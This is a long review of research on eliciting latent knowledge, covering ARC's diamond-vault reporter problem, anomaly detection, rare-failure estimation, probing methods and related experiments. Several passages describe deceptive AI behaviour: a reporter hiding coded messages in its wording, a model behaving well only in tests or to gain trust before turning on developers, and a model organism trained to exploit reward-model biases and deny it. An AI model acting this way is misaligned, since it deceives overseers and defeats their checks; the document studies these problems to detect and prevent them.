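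The main experiment could easily have happened without ELK. Machine-learning researchers had long studied training on unreliable labels, and some had already reported that it is surprisingly hard to train one network to copy another's predictions. Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, had also proposed studying oversight with less and more capable humans. ELK shaped the analysis of copied errors and the warning attached to it, but probably not the decision to run the study.

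Harris and colleagues published Evaluation-Conditioned Training (ECT) in August 2026 and present it explicitly as a response to ELK. In ordinary post-training, a model receives feedback without any description of who is giving it. ECT labels each training example with a description of the evaluator, including the evaluator's faults. In deployment, the label describes a better evaluator than any used in training.

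One of their two experiments trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to check sums such as 3 + 5. The simulated evaluator was suggestible to a degree *s*, drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. The model earned 1 point for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for accepting it. Since *s* averages 1, a model that isn't shown *s* earns as much on average by accepting wrong answers as by rejecting them. This is close to the tie between ARC's two reporters. ECT breaks the tie by showing the model *s* as a percentage. The researchers then tested the model with a label of 0%, lower than any in training.

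Wrong agreement fell to 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages over nine training runs. The model learned to use the label well in six of them and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

The other experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. An AI grader judged 64.8% of the paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the model was trained without the labels. Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0% with the same request for balance, so ECT recovered a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted data. The grader came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the training data, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction.

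This design uses ELK's distinction, since ECT lets the model read what the evaluator's limits are. But the experiments leave out what makes ELK hard, which is that the SmartVault's designers have no training cases that reward the reporter for knowing more than the labellers do. In the arithmetic task, *s* is below 1 about half the time. The reward already favours correcting the user in those cases, and the model can identify them from the label.

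ECT also comes close to training a human simulator on purpose and then replacing the human with a better one. ARC's breaker had already described a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough observer, and that reporter still fails on tricks no human would have thought of. Harris and colleagues raise the related problem that a model may not believe in the ideal evaluator and may keep answering for the real ones. They also acknowledge that ECT is closely related to inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts include instructions that justify the unwanted behaviour. That line of work could have led to something like ECT without ELK.

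In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) built something much closer to ARC's reporter. They add a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to a language model. The model first answers a user with the adapter off. The researchers then switch the adapter on and insert a prompt asking for a review, and an "honest persona" reports on the answer and ends with a pass or a fail. Because the adapter is off while the model answers, training the persona cannot change what users see. ARC similarly wanted adding a reporter to leave the model's ordinary work almost unaffected.

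The training data reflects ELK's distinction. Dietz and colleagues reasoned that if someone who saw only the model's output could have written the reviews, the persona would learn to simulate that person. So they gave the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extra information. It wrote two versions of the instructions for each task, one neutral and one designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, and then wrote the reviews knowing which version had produced which answer.

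ARC had considered much the same idea, in which the person who operates the vault labels the data. Its counterexample also applies here, because the persona could learn to predict what a well-informed Claude would write. To check for this, the researchers needed a test in which the model knew something that Claude did not.

Anthropic had created a suitable model organism, a model trained to have a known flaw. It is a version of Llama-3.3-70B that exploits invented biases in its reward model, such as a supposed preference for mentioning countries' populations. Anthropic also trained it to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues used an open replication of this model. None of their training examples contained the invented biases, but half of the test answers exploited one.

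| Who reviews the answer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flawed model, without the persona | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B reading the answer | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The honest persona, best version | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract compares the persona's 96% with a reported figure near zero, which makes the gain look larger than it is. A model that denies everything scores 50% on the same balanced test. The ordinary Llama's 72.2% is a better baseline because it shows how much a reviewer can detect from the text alone. The gap of about 24 points is still large, although the researchers trained each version only once. The written reviews are better evidence than the score because many name the invented biases. The persona could not have learned those details by imitating Claude's reviews, which never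 mentioned them.

A second experiment tried to measure how much the persona relies on inside knowledge. Dietz and colleagues swapped the instructions attached to the answers, pairing answers written under neutral instructions with instructions designed to tempt the model, and vice versa. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a Gemma model trained and tested on its own answers. It fell by 4.5 points when the answers came from a Qwen model, whose reasoning Gemma could not have known. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. The estimate is rough because the two trained Gemma models may also differ in other ways.

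This is the closest any of the papers comes to a result that ELK's concepts made possible. A team that thought only about accuracy could have stopped at 96%. But the paper cites ELK only briefly, as motivation for eliciting knowledge, and doesn't credit it with the idea of the simulated reviewer. Any careful researcher training a model on another model's reviews might have had the same worry. ELK's distinction clearly fits the design, but its influence on the result is a guess.

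The persona also did very badly at spotting fabricated statistics unless its training had covered them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model can invent a number without representing it as false, in which case there may be no knowledge to elicit. The invented biases are easy to describe in plain English, so the test doesn't address ontology identification, ARC's central difficulty.

### What researchers already had

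ARC did not claim to have discovered the problem. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model of the world. If the new model doesn't include the things the goal refers to, the goal may no longer be well defined. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the example of a program meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. An AI whose model of physics no longer treated atoms as basic would need some way to identify carbon in that model.

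Other precursors come closer to the human simulator. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, imagines teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of its webcam while another looks at the scene. The AI could learn what makes people think a strawberry is there, rather than whether one is there. Christiano and colleagues called this essentially the same counterexample as theirs.

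In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of the worlds, a genocide is quietly taking place. Unless the AI draws attention to it, the person will probably rank that world the same as an otherwise similar one, even though they would prefer the one without the genocide. The example already distinguishes what the AI knows from what its evaluator can see.

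Christiano and colleagues said that readers who find ELK important should give significant credit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers had worked on ontology identification for years. They considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification" but chose a new name, partly because it would mean more to people who think in terms of machine learning.

ARC's own contribution was to restate an old puzzle about agents' goals as a problem in training a network. Earlier discussions were often about borderline cases, such as whether an odd arrangement of atoms counts as a strawberry, while ARC kept to questions with clear answers. ARC also described two specific reporters that the same training data could produce, so one could calculate how their answers would differ.

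Suppose the vault's software keeps reading one spot in memory, which can corrupt the camera. The predictor models this effect and assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't know about the memory trick gives each a 1% chance, so when the diamond looks safe, they consider the two explanations equally likely.

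A human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of all cases and a successful defence in about 25%, but both in only 0.5%. If the two were unrelated, it would report both in about 6% of cases. A direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, without the same tendency for one to exclude the other. ARC suggested penalising reporters that show this tendency, then found that a bad reporter might learn to disguise it. The calculation doesn't require knowing what happened in any particular theft. Researchers would probably not have thought of it without first describing both reporters.

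Much of the rest would probably exist without ELK. *Truthful AI* defined honesty and lying two months before ARC's report, and it also discussed negligent falsehoods, which don't require intent to deceive. *The MASK Benchmark* shows that researchers could measure lying without drawing on ARC, and work on unreliable labels would have led others to study models that copy their supervisors' errors. Before ARC's report came out in December 2021, Christiano had already published a proposal built on the contrast between answering honestly and predicting what a human would answer. Experimenters would probably have taken up that contrast without the report, though later and perhaps without names that made it easy to design a test around.

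## What the theory-first work has produced since 2021

In the report that introduced ELK, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. They gave no probability and didn't define "significant", so the record allows only a rough grade of their forecast.

### The prize and the forecast

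The Alignment Research Center first asked other people for ideas, offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 in early 2022 for training strategies that might solve ELK. By its own count, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The main prizes averaged about $7,800.

One winning idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI. The second AI sees the reporter's answers but not the predictor's activations, and it has to forecast something that depends on what happened in the vault. If a thief has taken the diamond, an honest reporter would help the second AI by saying so, while a human simulator would mislead it by saying "the diamond is safe". The counterexample is a human simulator that hides information in its wording. It could write "the diamond is safe" when that is true and "the diamond's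 safe" when the diamond is gone. The second AI learns the code and forecasts well, but a person would take both answers to mean that the diamond is safe.

By the end of 2022 ARC did not have the solution it hoped for, because no strategy had survived ARC's attempts to break it. ARC deserves partial credit for understanding the difficulty, since it had found more ways for a strategy to fail and had recognized that it lacked a general way to explain why a network produces its outputs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, published late that year, posed an open problem that ARC called central to its approach to ELK. But ARC hasn't shown that solving ELK requires solving that problem.

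### What ARC means by an explanation

The presumption of independence means treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians use it to guess answers they cannot prove. Near a billion, for example, about one number in 21 is prime. If *n* being prime had no bearing on whether *n* + 2 is prime, both would be prime about once in every 430 numbers. This guess is too low because *n* and *n* + 2 are either both odd or both even. Correcting for that doubles the estimate, and similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on bring it to about one in 325, which is very close to the real frequency.

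Each correction accounts for structure that the first guess left out, and the estimate improves without anyone counting pairs of primes. ARC wants to do the same for neural networks. It uses *mechanistic explanation* to mean a mathematical account of a network's computation that predicts how the network will behave. The explanation may be far too large for a person to read, as long as a computer can use it.

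In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that a "mechanistic" estimate must never assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. In his example, each number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to 40, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that the average should be about zero and corrects only for the 1,000 numbers it has checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

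The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better here. If the starting argument had been wrong, the estimate could have been terrible, and ARC would have looked for a better argument. ARC's restriction is meant for models that might behave differently when nobody is testing them. If a model is honest in 10,000 tests because it recognises them as tests, sampling gives no warning that it might be dishonest outside them.

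ARC is betting on its *no-coincidence principle*, a name the mathematician Timothy Gowers also uses. The principle holds that whenever a computation does something that looks wildly unlikely, some structure explains it. ARC also expects the explanation to be not much longer than the surprising statement itself. David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, has pointed out that the Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case for this view. The conjecture says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple argument for it.

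ARC plans to explain a large model by running an automated search alongside its training, at a small fraction of the training cost. The search would follow the training because a finished network might be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than running it would, and the same could be true of a network's weights.

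This plan would be awkward for a company to adopt, because companies often keep post-training a base model they built much earlier, and by then ARC would have missed most of the training. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepted that this could be fatal to its plans and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Catching a theft by its cause

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means checking whether a model's output on a new input arises for the same reasons as its outputs on a trusted set of inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed it as a route to ELK in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, again using the diamond example.

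Suppose the developers collect thousands of cases in which nobody could have tampered with the camera, and in all of them the predictor forecasts a video of a diamond. They find an explanation for this regularity, which is that the diamond stays on the pedestal, light from it reaches the lens, and the camera records the light. Later the AI proposes a complicated new plan, and the predictor again forecasts a video of a diamond. The detector checks whether the usual explanation still accounts for the forecast. If a thief would feed the camera a recording, the video no longer depends on what is on the pedestal, so the detector raises an alarm and people reject the plan.

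This approach is attractive because nobody has to label the difficult cases, so there are no mistaken labels for a human simulator to copy. It also doesn't require anyone to find the predictor's concept of a diamond, because the detector works with whatever normally causes diamonds to appear on camera.

The difficulty is deciding which differences count. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots for the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place. Nothing like this happened in the trusted cases, so it is unclear whether the diamond is on camera for the usual reason. Matolcsi doubts that any boundary would accept this case as normal and still catch camera tampering, and he suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set off the alarm. His colleagues expected false alarms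 only in stranger situations. Matolcsi admits that this disagreement may be meaningless, since nobody had a working algorithm to argue about.

He also doubts that the method would catch a model that had behaved well only to gain trust. Such a model would turn on its developers for the same reason it had always behaved well, which was to gain power.

ARC had an idea for telling tampering apart from unusual events. If you delete half the actions in an honest plan, the diamond may be stolen, but all the cameras will agree that it is gone. If you do the same to a plan to fake the video, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thinks this is clever but sees several problems. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets to check, although a good search might avoid most of them. If the AI hires people to do the tampering, deleting some of its actions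 may mean they never get hired, so the cameras still agree. And if a robber is attacking the cameras, deleting half of an honest AI's defences also makes them disagree, so the detector would flag the AI's defence as tampering. ARC had no answer to this last case.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested simpler detectors on models trained to behave differently under certain conditions. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous behaviour very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues thought such methods might be useful when little is at stake. The results don't show whether ARC's version would work, because it needs explanations that nobody can yet produce.

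By 2026 anomaly detection was an optional part of ARC's plan, and work on it had mostly stopped. Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View* that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't say how it would work, and he doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

ARC now puts more effort into *low probability estimation*, which means calculating how often a model will do something so rare that testing is unlikely to reveal it. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each request, testers who sample a million requests still have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. Over a billion requests, the model will fail about 1,000 times.

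Training has the same blind spot, because gradient descent doesn't adjust the weights to prevent a disaster that never comes up during training. With a good enough estimate of the disaster's probability, developers could train the model to lower that estimate without ever having seen the disaster happen. Winer says ARC hopes to find structure as training adds it to the model, use that structure to improve the estimate of the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model against the estimate.

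In the vault example, the developers could ask how likely it is that a thorough investigation would find the diamond missing. They could not investigate every plan the AI considers, so they would calculate this probability instead. Someone replying for ARC in the comments on *Returning to ARC* describes this use. When a model started to do something terrible, the estimated probability that an investigation would turn up something terrible would jump, though the estimator would never report that the model was trying to deceive anyone. The commenter concedes that this fails if the deception is good enough to survive an investigation, and says that part of the problem still needs philosophical work.

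Low probability estimation could give ARC much of what it wanted from the reporter, including warnings about thefts that leave the camera footage looking normal. But it doesn't answer questions in ordinary language, and someone still has to define a catastrophe precisely enough for a computer to estimate its probability. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the wider question of what a model should be aligned to.

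### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very sceptical that the plan could work. Most of his doubts are about finding explanations in the first place.

Matolcsi worries most about what ARC calls *empirical regularities*. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of a fact about American political history, which an explanation of the network has to take as given. But an explanation that can take facts as given could also assume that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which would make the explanation useless for finding deception. ARC needed a way to allow the first assumption and exclude the second, and Matolcsi noticed that his colleagues kept postponing their hardest questions until they had one.

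Another objection concerns *capacity allocation*, or how the search for an explanation should use its limited capacity. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't connected them. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards. But a search that rewards such connections might use all its capacity rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model doesn't know, and never reach the facts about deception. ARC could reward only the connections that the model has made, but it would then have to define what a model understands, which is a problem ELK was supposed to help with.

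His other main objection concerns explanations that rely on an agent's goals. We expect to find food in a shop because its employees are competent and their job is to stock the shelves, and we rarely need to know more. In a world full of people and AI systems, short explanations will often contain steps like this. But "the vault's AI wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is very capable" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the video. Matolcsi never learned how ARC would decide when such a step was acceptable.

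One of ARC's researchers discussed the first objection with colleagues and came to agree with much of it. Any realistic use of ARC's methods would have to deal with empirical regularities, because real models learn from real data. The researcher still thought it would be easier to start by learning to explain purely mathematical behaviour.

### Christiano's replies

When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 he answered these objections one by one, and some of his answers change the plan considerably.

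In 2025, ARC thought it might have to treat some facts about computation as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. Christiano now thinks that was a mistake. ARC intends to explain everything about any process that happens entirely inside a computer. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC should be able to calculate that figure from the rules of chess and the two programs, more accurately than it could by using the same computing power to play games.

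That leaves facts about the outside world, which the explanation has to learn from data. Christiano's rule is to prefer simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the rule counts heavily against assuming it. It would be better to assume many small facts from which the good behaviour follows. Winer gives a related reason for treating facts about the world differently from facts about the model. Training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world that way. We can therefore count how often users ask for help with homework, while still insisting on a mechanistic account of what the model does with their requests.

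Christiano's answer to the capacity problem depends on a change in the mathematics. ARC used to imagine a single estimator, *G*(*X* | *π*), where *X* is the quantity to estimate, such as a model's error rate, and *π* is the explanation. It now imagines a family of them:

*G*ₘ(*X* | *π*)

Here *m* is the amount of computation the estimator may use. If *X* comes from a network with random weights, *π* can be empty because there is no learned structure to explain, and the estimate improves as *m* grows. If *X* comes from a trained network, *π* has to describe the structure the network learned. For a model with a trillion parameters, Christiano hopes to find, during training, one explanation of about a trillion parameters that works for most questions about the model. A very specific question that takes *n* bits to state might need about *n* more bits of explanation.

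The search would then no longer have to choose which features of the network to explain. It would try to capture everything training had put into the network, and leave the endless unstructured details for the estimator to handle within its computing budget. It would still have to choose which facts to learn about the outside world. Christiano wants the explanation to learn roughly what the model has learned, by learning whatever it needs to predict the model's loss. In the gravity example, an explanation of a model that had never connected apples with the Moon would presumably not need Newton's physics.

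He largely accepts the objection about goals. If the vault's AI builds another AI to do the work, ARC cannot promise that the new one will be aligned, and the first AI may not know whether it is. ARC's methods would still be available to help with the new system.

These replies make the plan easier to follow, but it now depends on explaining everything training has put into a network, using a practical amount of computation. Christiano acknowledges that this looks much more ambitious, but he thinks the difficulty now comes at an earlier step, where ARC can find out sooner whether it is wrong. He has also set the real-world part aside until that step works. The main thing to check is therefore whether ARC can explain a trained network in a purely mathematical setting, and it has published some networks on which to test this.

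### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, each with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | What ARC can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully understood |
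| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood; estimate roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood; no estimate that competes with sampling |

The smallest case shows what ARC means by success. With two numbers, the network only has to pick the smaller. The possible pairs of inputs form a plane, which the network divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, its choice depends on the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the inputs and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers that come from the weights. In four of the wedges, the network is always right if the correct one of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger. The other two contain the line where the inputs are equal, so the network is accurate there only if *a*₀ and *a*₁ almost match. They match to about one part in 2,048. From this mismatch ARC calculated an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which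 is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

ARC also has a method for judging whether an explanation is complete, called surprise accounting. Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, wrote about it in June 2024. Each check that could have gone either way adds one bit to the explanation's total. For the smallest network, ARC checked the signs of ten parameters and the sizes of four (14 bits), which coefficient was larger in four wedges (4 bits), and the two near-matches (about 11 bits each), for a total of 40 bits. An explanation counts as complete if its total is no more than the amount of selection that training used to find the network, and ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly low enough.

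Checking wedge by wedge becomes impossible for deeper networks, because the number of wedges grows exponentially. For the 432-parameter network, the researchers looked for recognisable parts instead. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One tracks the largest number seen so far, leaving out the most recent, and others compute similar maximums with a different number left out. These maximums are useful for finding the second-largest number, and the researchers used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that scored 99%. But they could not explain most of the other neurons or calculate the trained network's accuracy. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to calculate that accuracy as efficiently as sampling estimates it.

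A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have done so with a private tool that reads networks from their weights. The reported accuracy of the network, 0.953019, exactly matches the figure from random sampling. Sampling has random error, so an independent calculation should almost always differ slightly. An exact match is more likely if the tool sorted the network's errors in that same sample into categories, which would describe the errors without predicting how many there are.

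In its reply in the same discussion, ARC says openly that it can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC does claim to understand the smallest of these models, but people did that analysis by hand, and ARC needs a method that a computer can run on any network. A model with a trillion parameters is about 30 billion times the size of the largest network that ARC more or less understands.

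### Better estimates for random networks

ARC has done much better with untrained networks. In 2025 it began to organise its work around the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, some mechanistic method can estimate average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. For trained networks, the method may also need an explanation to work from. The principle gave ARC a measurable target, and one of its researchers described progress that year as the fastest since at least 2022.

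The main result came in May 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function to each number. In most of their experiments, the function was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. They gave the networks random weights and estimated the average output over random inputs.

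A sampler runs the network on *N* inputs and averages the results. Its mean squared error is the output's variance divided by *N*. Wu and colleagues start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. They keep track of a limited set of statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, the second-order ones describe how the neurons vary together, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. Matrix multiplication changes the cumulants in a simple way, but the fixed function does not, so the researchers approximate its effect with a truncated series. Raising *K*, the highest order of cumulant they keep, takes more computation and gives a more accurate answer if the network is wide enough.

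They proved that their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width *n*, provided the number of layers is fixed, the network is wide enough and the target error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial functions, which exclude ReLU, so they ran experiments on ReLU networks. At a width of 256, their method was around 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers, and between 10 and 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that used the most compute did worse than sampling.

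The paper also tests low probability estimation directly. The researchers changed the last step so that a neuron outputs 1 if its value exceeds a high threshold and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a small probability. They compared their method with sampling that used about the same computation, enough for 5,695 runs. For events rarer than one in 5,695, sampling does worse on average than always guessing zero. If the probability is about one in 570,000, there is a 99% chance that none of the runs produces the event. The mechanistic estimate was off by less than 30% for events this rare, and it beat every alternative tested until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

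This is the best evidence so far that ARC's approach can do something sampling can't. Wu and colleagues also note its limits. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, but their current code spends most of its running time on steps that make up a small share of that count. They had a formula for the inputs, but nobody has one for the questions people type into a chatbot. Random networks also have no knowledge to elicit. The researchers could use their method to train a small network to imitate a random one, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. One possible reason is that the method's guarantees hold only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. The researchers expect estimates for trained networks to need a record of the training.

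### The white-box challenge

The paper left an obvious weakness in handling deep networks. To help fix it, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of the average output of random networks. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, and as much help from AI as they liked. ARC strongly expected the best possible method to avoid sampling altogether.

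The first full round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. Among the published entries, methods that ran inputs through the network performed best. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the entries, reports that ARC's third-order method fell from 46 times better than sampling at a depth of 4 to about 1.3 times better at a depth of 32, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Simpler methods that track only averages and variances were about 40 times worse than sampling.

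The leading published entries ran the network on random or carefully chosen inputs, with help from mechanistic calculations. One team first used little compute to estimate which neurons would almost always output zero and which would almost always be active. It handled those neurons with formulas and used samples only for the rest. This combination is useful, but it is still far from eliminating the need for samples.

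The published entries may not represent the best methods. According to the census, one participant scanned 1,405 scored submissions and found 864 that beat their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The top entries had errors around a hundred times smaller than those of the best published ones, but their makers did not explain how they worked. They could have found a much better technique, or they could have fitted their answers to the organisers' reference values, which came from sampling and contained some random error. Testing the entries on new networks would help distinguish these explanations.

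The next round, announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, closed to submissions on 17 October 2026. Its rules banned some kinds of code that the first round had allowed, and its networks were 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. The new dimensions should suit ARC's methods better, because Wu and colleagues conjecture that the methods' error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *n* is the width. *L*/*n* was about 1/8 in the first round and about 1/64 in the second, the same as in the four-layer networks on which ARC had already beaten sampling. A win for mechanistic methods in the second round would therefore be weaker evidence about very deep networks than a win in the first would have been.

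## What experiments on models' hidden knowledge found

While ARC worked on theory, other researchers tried to read knowledge directly out of language models. An influential early attempt was *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022), published a year after ARC's report. Collin Burns, later the first author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong study, and his colleagues wanted a method that used no human labels, so that it would have no human mistakes to copy.

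### Contrast-Consistent Search

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), assumes that "Yes" and "No" can't both be correct answers to a clear question. The researchers write out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", to make a contrast pair. They then record the model's activations on each text. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, so to remove its effect they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They hope that much of the remaining difference reflects which text is true.

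A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, because otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything.

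| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows give opposite answers and have the same loss. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups without showing which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever labeling of the groups scored higher, so they used the correct answers for that one decision. They also described a way to avoid this in principle.

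"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, leaving one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on most of the data. CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed. Nearly two-thirds of CCS's four-point gain over corrected direct questioning came from one model, T5, and CCS did slightly worse than corrected direct questioning on another, RoBERTa.

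A smaller test came closer to ELK. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, to push the models toward giving more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, which read the same model's activations, went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the information it used had not got worse along with the model's answers.

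### Whatever stands out most

ARC had considered checking a reporter's answers for consistency, but suspected that a dishonest reporter could always pass. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved something similar about CCS. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "cat", a probe can output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero, so this probe scores as well as one that detects truth. A human simulator would pass too, because a person who believes the diamond is on the pedestal also denies that it's missing.

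The proof shows that such probes can score perfectly, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran experiments. In one, they tested whether CCS could tell if film reviews were positive after adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS classified the reviews no better than chance. Many of its probes had learned to detect the random word perfectly.

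In another experiment, each prompt included an opinion of the review from a character called Alice, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. In a third, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and always giving the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it didn't include her answer for the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and did relatively well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting points.

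A probe that reports Alice's opinion looks a lot like a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same problem, because representing what many kinds of people believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs will also be consistent. Burns had argued that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many. They also acknowledged that, in the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, the probe may simply have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt.

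Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answers. CCS couldn't distinguish those answers from other features that also met its consistency condition. Correct labels solve this problem, but nobody can supply them in ELK's hard case.

### Alice and Bob

Farquhar and colleagues called for testbeds to compare methods. The same month, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, released one designed around ARC's problem. They wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and fine-tuned eight models on each, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes a particular kind of mistake when the name is "Bob". For example, when "Bob" is in an arithmetic prompt, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too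 high, so it labels 27 + 41 = 78 true and 27 + 41 = 68 false.

The main test simulates the situation of a developer who can check only easy cases. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions, then used them on Bob's hard ones, where the model's own answers were unreliable. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

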